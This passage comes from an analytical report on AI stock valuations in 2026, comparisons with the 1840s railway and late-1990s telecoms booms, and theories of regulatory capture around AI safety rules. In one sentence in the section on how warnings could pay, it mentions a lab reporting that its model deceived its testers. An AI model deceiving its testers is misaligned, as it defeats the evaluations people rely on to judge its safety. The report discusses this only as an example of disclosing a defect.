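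Greenwood and colleagues also found that, in the booms that crashed, prices had accelerated more, volatility had risen, young companies had gained more than old ones, and companies had issued more new shares. The increase in new shares fits 2026, when SpaceX, Anthropic and the memory chipmaker SK Hynix carried out the three largest stock market listings on record. But the researchers measured share issues across an industry, so three listings match their measure only loosely. Fast sales growth did not distinguish the American booms that lasted from those that crashed, so AI companies' rising revenue is less reassuring than it seems.

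### The falls of 2026

AI shares fell and recovered repeatedly in 2026, according to Investing News Network. By the end of March the Nasdaq was in a correction, a fall of at least 10% from its peak. It was setting records again by May, and chip shares had their best quarter ever. They dropped in June after Broadcom repeated its long-term forecast for AI revenue instead of raising it. They fell again in July, and once more in September after Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, but recovered from the September fall within about a week.

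The worst period began in mid-October. By the week ending 20 November, the S&P 500 was in a correction and the Nasdaq-100, which tracks the largest companies on the Nasdaq exchange, had briefly fallen more than 20% below its peak. It fell below that level again days later and recovered at the end of the month.

The layers of the industry fared differently.

- Chipmakers: Nvidia's market value fell from $4.49 trillion in March to $3.6 trillion on 19 November, a drop of 20%. At the start of December, SK Hynix was about 30% below its September high.
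- Neoclouds: CoreWeave's shares fell several times because of worries about its debt. In mid-October a chart of the rising yields on its bonds spread on social media, and the slump in its shares and bonds set off a worldwide fall in AI shares. CoreWeave later said that it would not sell ordinary bonds at current prices and would borrow against its customers' contracts.
- Hyperscalers: Microsoft's market value rose from $3.02 trillion in March to $3.8 trillion on 19 November, a gain of 26%. During the September fall, investors had moved money out of chipmakers and into software and large technology companies.

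On this evidence, investors worried most about companies that depend on continued building or on borrowed money. But shares in two hyperscalers, Microsoft and Oracle, also fell on 4 December, along with Nvidia's, after a report that OpenAI had missed its revenue targets.

The falls had several other causes. Long-term interest rates on American government debt reached their highest level since 2002, and the Federal Reserve raised its own rate for the first time since 2023. In the earlier example, a share was worth $80 with 5% growth and a 10% required return. If investors require 11% instead, the share is worth only $67, a fall of 17%, even though they expect the same payments from the company.

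The resignation of Nvidia's Jensen Huang in November also hurt a nervous market, and his return as chief executive later that month set off a sharp one-day rally. Neither event changed how much customers would pay for AI. In the midterm elections, candidates campaigned on data centres' use of power and water, and Democratic gains made it more likely that new rules would slow construction, which would make data centres less valuable by delaying their income. New export rules added to the uncertainty, and banks paused a large loan for Nvidia chips in Malaysia.

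Rising financing costs are consistent with CoreWeave's troubles, but so many causes acted in the same weeks that nobody can separate their effects precisely.

### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic sold its first public shares during the November falls, at $83 each, above the planned range of $70 to $78. On 19 November, the first day of trading, the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, while the Nasdaq and the S&P 500 each lost more than 2%, according to Gulf News' *AI giant Anthropic achieves historic $1.75 trillion valuation on first trading day*.

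The public sale raised $81.3 billion. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* reports that a private placement raised another $26 billion from Nvidia, Broadcom, Google, Microsoft and three other chipmakers. Several of these investors also supply Anthropic's computing, so their purchase is weaker evidence of confidence than the public sale.

| Date | Price |
|---|---|
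| 18 November, offer price | $83.00 |
| 19 November, first close | $97.17 |
| 25 November, lowest price | $73.85 |
| 27 November, close | $91.88 |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 |
| 4 December, close | $126.00 |

By 4 December Anthropic's shares were 52% above the offer price. Gulf News put the company's market value at $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, but the German article *Anthropic Aktie* (2026) gives $1.66 trillion at the much higher December price. The first figure includes employees' stock options and restricted shares, which the second appears to leave out. Including them, Anthropic was worth about $2.3 trillion on 4 December.

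To justify that price, Anthropic would need to make a profit of about $183 billion a year in five years' time. This assumes that investors want a return of 10% a year, that the company pays no dividends, and that its shares then trade at 20 times its annual profit. If it kept 30 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit, it would need annual revenue of about $610 billion, nine times its third-quarter pace. Revenue would have to grow by 55% a year for five years, far more slowly than it grew in 2026 but from a much larger base.

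At the low of 25 November, the same calculation gives a profit of $107 billion. Anthropic's prospects are unlikely to have improved by 70% in nine days. *Anthropic Aktie* links the rally to several pieces of news, including Anthropic's decision to delay training its next large model by six weeks, an analyst's forecast of strong growth, and the company's entry into MSCI's share indices.

Funds that track an index have to buy shares in its companies at whatever price the market sets. The analytics firm Intropic estimated that such funds would buy up to 30% of the Anthropic shares on offer by the end of the year. Anthropic sold only about 5% of the company, so even modest buying can raise the price sharply. The effect could reverse on 15 December, when existing holders may sell up to 303 million more shares, according to finanzen.at's *Is Anthropic Stock a Buy Before Its Dec. 15 Share Unlock?*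 (2026).

### What a fall or a recovery can show

A fall in share prices does not show whether investors' expectations were reasonable when they bought. Early in 2026, software shares fell because Anthropic's new agents looked capable enough to take software companies' customers. Memory chip shares fell after Google Research published a way to run AI models with far less memory. Both falls happened because AI had become more useful or cheaper to run, which is not what people usually mean by an AI bubble bursting.

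A recovery in share prices is equally weak evidence that there is no bubble. Buyers may return because they expect others to, and the computer hardware boom shows how far prices can rise after they first look excessive. A share can also be overpriced both before and after a fall.

Price movements are more informative when they follow news about what customers pay, such as the report on OpenAI's missed targets. Anthropic's shares rose by 4% on the day of that report, while most other AI shares fell. Investors may have concluded that customers were moving from OpenAI to Anthropic, which would be bad for OpenAI and its suppliers but would not mean that demand for AI was weak. One day's trading can't settle that, and a missed target does not prove that the original forecast was unreasonable.

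### Is the bubble confined to some layers?

In May 2026 Wang and Chen suspected a bubble in only some parts of the industry: private model developers, speculative data centre projects and application companies with thin profits. They considered the leading chip and cloud companies better supported because these already earned large revenues.

Their paper adds very little evidence because it is mainly a review and has no new data. They list the idea that bubbles are concentrated in certain layers as a hypothesis for future research, and outline the data and tests needed. They wrote before the autumn falls.

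The evidence supports their advice to judge each layer separately. Microsoft's value rose between March and November while Nvidia's fell, and lenders treated CoreWeave's own debt as much riskier than a loan backed by its contract with Meta.

The evidence on which companies are in a bubble is weaker. Sarkar and Wells found explosive prices mostly among chip companies, the layer that Wang and Chen considered among the safest. These findings don't directly contradict each other, because fast-growing profits can also make prices accelerate. But the chipmakers' strong current profits don't rule out a bubble, since they depend on how long customers keep building.

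Price tests also cannot be used on most of the companies that Wang and Chen suspect, because private companies have no daily share price. Anthropic now has one, and its shares have so far traded above their offer price. But they have traded for less than three weeks, and Chen and colleagues needed at least 50 months of prices for each run of their test on the Nasdaq.

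## Earlier investment booms: railways and telecoms

Historians know how the British railway boom of the 1840s and the American telecoms boom of the late 1990s ended. People who compare AI with these booms often fail to distinguish between three outcomes: whether the technology worked, whether society gained from it, and whether the first investors got their money back.

### British railways in the 1840s

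By 1843 Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway, and trains were a proven technology. Good harvests and low interest rates then set off a rush to build more. Railway companies needed Parliament's permission to force landowners to sell, and the mileage Parliament approved each year rose from 91 in 1843 to 4,538 in 1846. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) estimates that railway investment peaked in 1847 at £44 million, or 7.3% of gross domestic product (GDP). *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?* (Campbell and Turner, 2015) uses an estimate of 6.7%. By comparison, the roughly $700 billion that four cloud companies are spending in 2026 is a little over 2% of American GDP.

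Railway share prices peaked in August 1845 and had fallen by 66% by April 1850. Spending kept rising for two years after prices peaked, because companies had to finish a line to earn even a little from it.

Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, calculated shareholders' returns from railways that were already operating before the boom. With dividends included, £100 invested in January 1843 had grown to £190 at the peak but was worth £107 at the end of 1850. By then, the same sum invested in other large companies had become £157, and £100 invested in railways at the peak had shrunk to £56. Railway dividends rose from 4.4% of shareholders' paid-in capital to 7.3% in 1847, then fell to 2.9%. Campbell and Turner found that dividends had still not come near their earlier highs by 1870.

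Odlyzko estimates that investors' plans implied railway revenue of £60 million a year by about 1850, ten times the 1845 figure. Actual revenue in 1852 was £15 million. This comparison exaggerates the error, because investors expected at least 20,000 miles of track and only about 7,300 were open by then. It is fairer to compare the new lines with their own projections. They cost about 50% more to build than planned, earned 30–40% less revenue, and spent half of that revenue on running costs instead of the projected 40%.

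Suppose a company planned to build a line for £100 and earn 7% a year, a typical official projection. With running costs at 40% of revenue, it needed about £11.70 a year in revenue. If the line instead cost £150 and brought in £7.60 a year, half of which went on running costs, the company earned £3.80, or 2.5%, which was less than the roughly 3% paid by government bonds.

Railway mileage grew by 205% in the 1840s and passenger numbers by 180%, according to Campbell and Turner, but receipts from passengers grew by only 109%. The average passenger therefore paid about a quarter less, partly because companies now had to compete. Of the stretches of line between neighbouring stations in 1843, 67% had no alternative rail route that year, but only 18% still had none by 1850.

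Established railway companies did most of the building. Campbell and Turner defend the companies' managers, arguing that each company expected a rival to take its traffic if it did not expand, even though all of them might have been better off with less track. McCartney (2024), in *Managerial Failure in early Victorian Britain*, replies that the established companies began the expansion. If so, they were not simply reacting to newcomers, and the same doubt applies to the view that cloud companies are buying chips defensively.

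British society gained much more from the railways than the shareholders did. The Economist wrote in 1855 that the railways were an honour to the country but "commercially, they are great failures". Their revenue was 6% of GDP in 1905, and the network kept growing until the early 1920s, when it had about 24,000 miles. However, the historian William Quinn told Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, that funding the railways through a bubble left Britain with a badly designed network that still causes problems.

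### Could railway investors have known?

Odlyzko thinks that by mid-1846 anyone with ordinary arithmetic and a newspaper could have worked out that the country would not spend enough on rail travel to support all the planned lines. A widely read survey by the science writer Dionysius Lardner set out the key observation that October, but investors carried on for three more years.

Campbell judges investors less harshly. For each of 417 weeks, he compared the prices of railway shares with those of other companies, allowing for risk. When he ignored future dividends, railways looked overpriced in 80 of those weeks. When he allowed for how dividends would actually change over the next two years, they didn't look overpriced in any week. When he looked six years ahead, they looked overpriced in 41 weeks. Campbell calls this rational but short-sighted, because investors had judged the near future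 well but not the later years.

These accounts differ more on blame than on facts. Campbell's result is also a reason for caution about AI shares that look reasonably priced relative to the profits expected in 2027, since railway shares looked reasonable by a similar measure.

Inexperience does not explain the mistake. In *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, Campbell and Turner (2012) examined lists of people who had promised money to new lines. Women and clergymen, who were stereotyped as gullible investors, supplied 1.2% of the capital, while merchants supplied 31%. Knowing about past bubbles was no protection either. In *Charles Mackay’s own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania*, Odlyzko (2012) found that Mackay, who had written a famous book about bubbles and other popular delusions, was one of the boom's keenest supporters as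 a newspaper editor.

### American telecoms from 1996 to 2002

In 1996 Congress opened American telecoms markets to more competition, while engineers were learning to send far more data through each optical fibre. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the resulting boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000. The Business Times puts spending on networks at roughly $500 billion. Odlyzko's figure of about $100 billion covers only long-distance fibre, where the waste was worst.

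Many of the builders believed that internet traffic was doubling every three months. At that rate, it would have grown 16-fold a year and almost 17 million-fold between the end of 1994 and the end of 2000. Odlyzko calculated in *Internet growth* that, even with a generous estimate of 500 million people online, each would have been using about 1.5 million bits a second, day and night. Most had modems that could carry no more than 28,000 bits a second and used them for less than an hour a day.

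Traffic did grow that fast for a short time in 1995 and 1996, but then it roughly doubled each year. Over four years that is 16-fold growth, compared with more than 65,000-fold under the myth. In *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers, Odlyzko (2010) noted that an American government paper of April 1998 attributed a version of the claim, doubling every 100 days, to the network company UUNET. In a later message, Odlyzko (2010) explained that UUNET's executives had mostly been talking about their own network's capacity, not traffic. By 2000 the head of Level 3, which owned a large fibre network, was citing the claim to financial analysts as proof that America would run short of fibre.

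There was far too much fibre. In June 2001 Deseret News reported that only 5% of the fibre in the ground was active. The rest was "dark", with no equipment sending light through it. Most of the lit fibres were also nearly empty. A popular figure for the share of active capacity in use was 3%, which Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?* traces to a study by the bank Merrill Lynch. Merrill Lynch later put the share at 10.7% for 2002. Averages hide busy periods, as representatives of a fibre manufacturer objected, but peak traffic was only three to four times the norm. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* reports Odlyzko's estimate that in late 2002 all the traffic on America's main internet routes would, on average, have filled less than half of one fully equipped fibre.

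These percentages overstate the money wasted, because digging the trench is the main expense and extra strands in the same cable cost little. Hogendorn (2004), in *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001*, separated the routes companies owned from those they swapped with or leased from each other. He concluded that companies had done too much swapping and leasing but had not physically built too much.

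The new network companies failed because their prices fell faster and demand grew more slowly than they had expected. Many could not pay the interest on the money they had borrowed to lay cable, according to the Los Angeles Times (2002).

Some of that money came from the companies that sold them equipment. Lucent, a leading American manufacturer, agreed in 1998 to lend the young telecoms company Winstar up to $2 billion. In April 2001 Lucent refused to lend more, and Winstar went bankrupt. Lucent lost a customer and borrower at the same time as other customers were cutting their orders. Nvidia's guarantees for OpenAI's data centres carry the same kind of risk.

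The technology again worked, and the public gained from it. The glut created what the Richmond Fed called a buyer's market for long-distance capacity, and internet traffic eventually filled the cables, but only after WorldCom, Global Crossing and dozens of other companies had collapsed. Investors who bought bankrupt networks for a few cents on the dollar made large profits.

### How AI compares

| | Railways, 1840s | Telecoms, 1996–2002 | AI, 2026 |
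|---|---|---|---|
| Use of capacity | Trains well used, but revenue per mile fell 27% from 1845 to 1848 | About 5% of fibre active in 2001 | Most chips in use, with shortages |
| Life of the main asset | Decades | Decades | About two to six years for chips |
| Source of money | Mostly individual shareholders | Shareholders, lenders, equipment makers | Cloud companies' profits, bonds, private loans, investors in labs |
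| Growth in demand | Revenue up 14% a year from 1845 to 1852 | Traffic roughly doubled each year | Anthropic's revenue up twelvefold in a year |

AI capacity seems to be much better used than telecoms capacity was. Anthropic has been paying extra for chips at short notice, whereas telecoms companies in 2001 struggled to sell capacity even at very low prices. When chips do sit idle, a lack of electricity may be the cause. Microsoft's chief executive warned in November 2025 of "chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". But the railways were busy too, and their shareholders still lost money because each journey brought in less.

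The short life of chips makes a bust worse for the next owners. A cable that lasts 30 years still has 26 years of service left if it lies unused for the first four, while a chip that lasts five years has only one left after the same delay. Buildings and power connections would survive, but if they make up a third of the cost, as assumed in the earlier payback calculation, most of the money would still leave nothing behind. For the current owners, though, prices could recover sooner than they did for fibre, because the surplus would disappear within a few years if companies stopped buying chips.

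Debt is harder to compare because AI's borrowers differ so much. Quinn finds the 1840s reassuring, since banks mostly stayed out of railways and the damage was limited. But Britain had a severe financial panic in 1847, which many people blamed partly on railway building. The largest cloud companies have older businesses that can repay their bonds, an advantage few new telecoms companies had. However, the cloud companies' bond sales rose from about $17 billion in 2024 to $109 billion in 2025 and $194 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Business Times. Neoclouds and labs are more like the new telecoms companies because they depend on continued growth to meet fixed payments.

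Demand for AI has grown very fast, and the evidence for this is better than it was in telecoms. Anthropic's published accounts show revenue growing at almost exactly the rate of doubling every 100 days, or about 12.5-fold in a year. Internet traffic grew that fast only briefly. But the telecoms myth began when people assumed a real spurt would continue, and Anthropic's growth has already slowed to 47% a quarter.

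Odlyzko compared the revenue railway investors needed with the size of the economy, and the same check works for AI. The Business Times cites estimates that current and planned spending would require about $2.5 trillion of AI revenue a year. The earlier payback calculation gives a similar figure, about $2.2 trillion a year, if companies keep spending $1 trillion a year on equipment that lasts five years. Either figure is roughly 2% of the world's output, while the railway investors needed 10% of Britain's. The AI target is not absurd, but it is about 20 times the current combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Even at the 77% annual growth that OpenAI projects for itself, the two companies would take more than five years to reach it.

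### The railway boom that paid off

Investors in the 1840s had good reason for optimism because the previous railway boom had succeeded, even though it had looked like a bubble in 1840. In the mid-1830s, British investors committed more than 8% of a year's GDP to railways, and overruns roughly doubled the cost. Share prices soared and then collapsed. In January 1840, shareholders in a large group of railway companies, excluding the three best lines, had paid in £18.0 million for shares worth £14.9 million.

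By 1845 railway investment was a success. In *This time is different*, Odlyzko (2010) follows the holding of an investor who had one share in the London and South Western Railway and bought a proportional part of every new issue. By the end of 1843 the investor had paid in £95.50, nearly twice the £50 first expected, and the holding was worth £172. Most lines did less well, but railways in general were paying more than government bonds.

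Odlyzko found that standard histories mostly leave this boom out or describe only its crash. Charles Kindleberger's *Manias, Panics, and Crashes*, perhaps the best known of them, deliberately covers only booms that ended in a financial crisis. A reader who learns about booms from such books will conclude that they always end badly. Greenwood and colleagues avoided this bias by counting every steep rise, and only about half of those ended in a crash.

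Some people draw an optimistic lesson from the same history, that investors' losses are a necessary part of progress. Harford cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that American companies kept only 3.7% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, while the rest went mostly to consumers. Society can therefore gain a great deal from investments that ruin their owners, but the estimate doesn't imply that innovators usually lose money, because a small share of a very large benefit can still be a good return.

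Comparisons across technologies have further limits. Couper and colleagues argue that the telecoms boom can be understood only alongside the changes in telecoms technology and regulation, and Wang and Chen call such analogies "useful but dangerous" because AI companies make money differently. Odlyzko himself told Harford that he was unimpressed by the railway comparison, because people at least understood what a railway was for.

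Britain's railways are a closer comparison, because the country had three booms in the same technology. Investors who held on through the 1830s boom did well, while those of the 1840s and 1860s did badly, partly because early companies had taken many of the best routes. Campbell and Turner found that districts which got their first station between 1843 and 1850 had far fewer people than those connected earlier. By one estimate they cite, the York and North Midland Railway earned 10.1% in 1850 on the lines it had before the 1840s boom and lost 0.3% on those it added. AI investors could see the same split if chips bought early in the shortage pay for themselves and those ordered for 2028 do not.

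## Theory: how safety rules could protect large firms

British railway companies had to cut their fares in the 1840s partly because Parliament had approved so many competing lines. If Parliament had refused most of those lines, passengers would have paid more and the existing shareholders would have done better. Companies already in a market benefit when the government keeps new competitors out. The accusation against AI labs draws on economists' work on how companies get governments to do this.

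### Why an industry might want regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation*, the economist George Stigler (1971) argued that an industry usually obtains its own regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. Many economists had previously assumed that governments regulate industries to protect the public. Stigler listed four favours that companies seek from the state: cash, control over the entry of new rivals, measures that weaken substitute products or support complementary ones, and help with fixing prices.

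Control over entry is often worth more to established firms than cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it. America's limits on oil imports cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. Stigler argued that the oil industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but refiners would have had to share it with every new refinery. He also noted that the board regulating American airlines had not approved any new trunk airlines since it was created in 1938.

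Voters put up with such rules because each of them loses very little. If a rule raises what people pay for AI by $1 billion a year, each of 100 million households pays an average of $10 more, which is too little to justify the time needed to read the bill. If five labs share the gain equally, each receives $200 million a year and can afford a large team of lobbyists.

Stigler's evidence was weaker than his conclusion. In the early 1930s, American states set weight limits on lorries, which were taking freight from the railways. The limits were looser where farmers owned many lorries and where railways carried freight mostly over long distances, where lorries competed with them less. These two factors and road quality together accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel lorries, but only a quarter for six-wheel ones. Stigler also tried to predict when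 states began to license 11 occupations, including barbers and dentists, but admitted that the results were not robust.

Stigler's theory also gives reasons why AI labs might fail to get the rules they want. Small companies have more influence in politics than in the market, so they often win special treatment. Under the oil import limits, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they used, while the largest received only 3.8%. Stigler also found that licensed occupations sold their services to businesses less often than unlicensed ones did. He expected this because businesses have the means and motive to fight a rule that raises their costs. The labs' biggest customers are businesses, and Nvidia also has reason to oppose any rule that would reduce the number of AI developers.

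People now call Stigler's idea regulatory capture, although he never used the phrase in his article (Carrigan and Coglianese, *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*). His colleague Sam Peltzman later proposed a less sweeping version, in which a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still favour large companies (Conversable Economist, *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, 2022). Drug approval is an example, because established companies can pay for the required trials far more easily than small innovators can. AI rules would therefore not be bad merely because they helped the largest labs.

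### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle joined a White House council in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He expected companies to welcome his efforts to get rid of costly ones, but some industry representatives were afraid that he would succeed. His *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explained this with the kind of alliance that Andreessen later saw in AI. Yandle's example was laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays, which Baptists and bootleggers both supported. The Baptists made the cause respectable, which the bootleggers could not have done.

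Regulators have their own reasons to go along with such an alliance. Yandle observed that they prefer simple, uniform rules because these are easier to enforce and leave less room for embarrassing mistakes. Such rules can look fair but burden small companies much more than large ones.

R Street, an American think tank that favours free markets, applies the idea to AI and casts safety campaigners as the Baptists. It accepts that many of them are sincere and that people inside the industry may share their concerns. It argues that the results are the same whether or not they are sincere, because the costs of the rules fall mostly on small companies and new entrants. That may be true of the effect on competition, but the argument leaves out how much harm the rules would prevent. R Street would prefer private bodies to set the standards.

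### Raising rivals' costs

In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) analysed how a large company can gain by making competitors' products more expensive to supply. This is cheaper than trying to ruin them by selling below cost, because the company does not have to lose money first or hold a large reserve of cash. It also gains even if no rival closes. One example in the paper is a compulsory product standard, which may shut out rivals and cost the large company almost nothing.

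The lab in the earlier example has to match a rival's price of $1.20 and makes 20 cents on each unit. Suppose a new rule requires checks on every use of a model. The checks cost rivals 30 cents a unit but cost the lab only 5 cents, because it already does most of them. If the rivals raise their price to $1.50, the lab can do the same and make 45 cents a unit. With sales unchanged at five billion units, its yearly income after running costs rises from $1 billion to $2.25 billion.

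This strategy is profitable if the price rises by more than the large company's own average cost does, which is most likely when customers would not cut back much at a higher price. Salop and Scheffman's later paper, *Cost-Raising Strategies* (1986), lists lobbying for regulation among the methods. It also shows that the strategy can help or harm society overall, even before counting any harm that the rule prevents. Society may benefit, for example, if customers move from an inefficient rival to a company that can serve them at lower cost.

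### A compliance cost of $20 million

Many safety duties, such as an annual audit or a team that writes risk reports, cost about the same regardless of a company's sales. The table uses invented figures to show how a duty costing $20 million a year would affect companies of different sizes, with and without an exemption for those that earn less than $500 million.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost with an exemption below $500 million |
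|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 40% | None |
| $499 million | 4% | None |
| $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| $5 billion | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| $50 billion | 0.04% | 0.04% |

Without an exemption, the cost would probably force the smallest company to close but would barely affect the largest. The exemption protects the smallest company but not the one with $600 million in revenue, which is large enough to become a serious competitor. As a share of revenue, that company's cost is more than 80 times that of the company with $50 billion in revenue.

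The exemption also gives companies a reason to stay small. If a company keeps 10 cents of each dollar as profit, it makes about $50 million just below the limit and $30 million just above it. Its revenue has to reach $700 million before its profit is back to $50 million.

A fixed cost of this kind does not raise the cost of each extra sale, so the rivals that survive have no immediate reason to charge more. It helps a large company only by driving small ones out or discouraging new ones from starting. A $20 million audit is a small obstacle for a newcomer that has already raised several billion dollars to train a model, so it matters more for makers of modest models than for challengers at the frontier. If the cost rose with the number of models or users, the burden would fall more evenly on large and small companies.

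Some developers may be unable to comply with certain safety rules at any price. The policy researcher Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that developers of open-weight models often cannot monitor how people use them, and cannot stop users from removing the safeguards. A rule requiring either would cost a lab that runs its own models a modest sum, but could make it illegal to release an open-weight model. Exempting companies with low revenue would not help a large company that releases such models.

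Ball also warns about thresholds based on a model's characteristics, such as the computing used to train it. As the technology advances, a fixed threshold covers more models, eventually including those of companies too small to comply. A law that exempts small developers when it passes can therefore burden them a few years later, so its provisions for updating the threshold are as important as the original number.

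### Why AI may be prone to capture

Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) for three features that make AI especially open to capture: the technology changes quickly, companies know far more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Legislators who do not understand a technology have to ask the people who build it. A lab can then describe its own procedures as best practice, and if the rules require them, a competitor whose systems work differently has to rebuild those systems or stay out of the market. Companies can also share the cost of lobbying more easily when an industry has only a few large ones.

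Dickinson's main example is California's 2018 privacy law, which legislators rushed through to avoid a stricter ballot measure. Technology companies tried to shape the law rather than block it, and won softer requirements and useful exceptions. An official assessment expected small companies to bear a disproportionate share of the compliance costs. Dickinson does not accuse anyone of bad faith and accepts that the law gave users more rights. He opposes most laws written for particular technologies, so he has a reason to stress their side effects. His example is better evidence that companies weaken rules than that they seek them, because they got involved only once some kind of privacy law was almost certain.

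### Five ways a warning could pay

People who say that AI companies profit from warnings may mean different mechanisms, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

**Licences.** If nobody may train or sell a powerful model without permission, the labs that already have permission face fewer competitors, which is the control over entry that Stigler described. Vipra and Korinek observed in 2023 that limits on the use of large amounts of computing power, which OpenAI researchers had suggested, would be easier for established companies to bear, whatever the intention behind them. A licensing requirement protects a lab only if it covers the lab's most threatening rivals. An American licence for developers would do little against a Chinese open-weight model unless it also stopped American cloud companies from hosting the model.

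**Agreed slowdowns.** If two equally strong labs each spend $10 billion a year on training and then agree to halve it, each saves $5 billion and neither falls behind the other. Customers lose the better models they would have had. Such an agreement normally fails because each lab gains by cheating, but a law could enforce it. The labs would also need to keep outsiders from catching up. Vipra and Korinek accept that companies may have good reasons to coordinate on safety, and recommend that competition authorities say clearly which agreements they will allow.

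**Approval in place of liability.** Under Ball's proposal, a developer could volunteer for inspection by government-authorised private bodies in exchange for protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. If a lab faces a 1% chance each year of a $50 billion judgment in such a lawsuit, this protection is worth $500 million a year to it. A startup with $50 million gains much less, because it cannot pay out more than it has. Ball wants developers to meet a higher standard of care, and any developer could join. The public's gain depends on whether the inspectors are stricter than the courts would have been.

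Safety warnings can act as advertising by making a product sound powerful. In a paper cited by Vipra and Korinek, OpenAI researchers and others estimated that AI could eventually affect at least half the tasks of up to 49% of workers. Investors may read that as an estimate of the size of the market, even if workers read it as a threat. But publicity works without a law being passed, so it cannot explain why a company would support a particular bill. Advertising is also a poor explanation for some warnings. A lab that reports that its model deceived its testers is disclosing a defect, which may frighten away the business customers who bring in most of its revenue.

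**Diversion.** Talk of future catastrophes could draw attention away from harms that AI causes now. *Brainrot* (2026) compares the choice of which AI risks to address to regulatory capture, because the industry is among the groups that influence that choice. The paper argues that policymakers are overlooking AI addiction and the loss of skills that people stop practising. A legislature can pass laws on both kinds of harm, though its attention is limited. The case for diversion would be much stronger if companies supported bills on future dangers while fighting bills on present ones.

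### Profiting from the absence of rules

Companies can also capture policy by blocking regulation. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, experts worried mainly about missing, weak or lopsided regulation. A company can gain from blocking a rule even if doing so shuts out no competitors. For example, defeating a bill that would make labs pay for damage their models cause could be worth far more to a lab than any advantage over startups.

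Safety work itself can protect large firms. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that companies use techniques such as encryption, bias controls and model evaluations partly to influence the law. A company can cite its own tests to argue against letting a regulator run others.

Companies may also try to shift the duties to someone else. According to Vipra and Korinek, Google and Microsoft were among the companies that urged the European Union to regulate businesses that build products on general-purpose models rather than the models' developers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a mathematical model of this arrangement and finds that weak rules for only those businesses can backfire.

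A lab's public support for a law is therefore hard to interpret. The lab may support a mild bill because it expects a harsher one otherwise, as R Street also suggests. The mild bill looks like a sacrifice compared with having no law, but it saves the lab money compared with the harsher one.

### The rival explanation: a race nobody wants to lose

A company that believes its own warnings could ask for the same rules. Suppose two labs would each make $10 billion a year if accidents were impossible. Careful testing costs $1 billion. If only one lab tests, it also loses $4 billion of profit to its rival, which releases its models sooner. Each lab that skips testing adds $2 billion to each lab's expected losses from accidents, because a disaster would turn customers and governments against the whole industry. The table shows the first lab's expected profit.

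| | Rival tests | Rival skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| Lab tests | $9bn | $3bn |
| Lab skips testing | $12bn | $6bn |

The lab makes more by skipping the tests, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same incentives, so neither tests and each makes $6 billion, although each would make $9 billion if both tested. Economists call this a collective-action problem. A law that forced both labs to test would be worth $3 billion a year to each of them, and it would not keep any company out of the market.

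*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that AI companies do share such a risk to their reputation. It compares a possible AI disaster with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and warns that such a disaster could devastate the AI industry. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* supports another part of the argument with a model in which suitable standards for both the developer of a general-purpose model and the businesses that adapt it leave all of them better off than no regulation, because each can rely on the other to do its part. The model covers partners in a supply chain, not labs racing each other.

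The race explanation also involves self-interest, since the labs in the example gain even if their owners care only about money. But they gain because an accident is less likely, whereas under capture a company gains because its rivals are weaker. Both explanations can apply to the same company and the same law.

The race story does not justify heavy duties on startups whose models pose little danger. A national law also does not bind foreign labs, so a company that fears a foreign rival should want an international agreement or a way to restrict that rival. A market with fewer competitors would not necessarily be safer. Vipra and Korinek explain that competition may lead companies to neglect safety, but that a few very profitable companies could afford to build more powerful models sooner.

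### Five predictions

The two explanations lead to different expectations about what companies, investors and outsiders will do.

| Evidence | If the company wants to weaken rivals | If it believes its warnings and fears losing a race |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the rules bind | Newcomers and open-weight developers carry the heaviest burden | The most capable developers do, including the company itself |
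| Private lobbying | The company tries to lighten its own duties and keep those of its rivals | It asks for the same things in private as in public |
| Share prices when rules advance | Its owners gain and its rivals' owners lose | The owners of all the leading companies gain or lose together |
| Who else gives the warning | Mostly people who would profit from rules | Also people with nothing to gain, or something to lose |
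| Costs borne alone | None that would reduce its profits for long | Some, up to the point where it might fall behind |

The first prediction is the easiest to check, because anyone can read a bill. But a company that feared AI might also want to cover small developers if it thought their models were dangerous. The better test is whether a rule's duties depend on how dangerous a model is. Fear would not easily explain a company's support for a rule that covers a small company's harmless model but exempts a large company's risky one.

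A company whose private lobbying contradicts its public statements is not being candid, but what this suggests about its motives depends on which position it takes in private. A lab that praises regulation in public and works privately to defeat every bill is probably trying to avoid rules altogether. That is a form of capture, but it contradicts the claim that the lab wants rules to keep out competitors.

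Share prices are harder to interpret. In the testing example, both labs' owners gain when the law passes, so a rise in one lab's shares fits either explanation. If its rivals' shares fell at the same time, that would suggest exclusion. But exclusion could still be occurring without such a fall, because Salop and Scheffman showed that higher costs can sometimes raise prices enough to increase the rivals' profits too.

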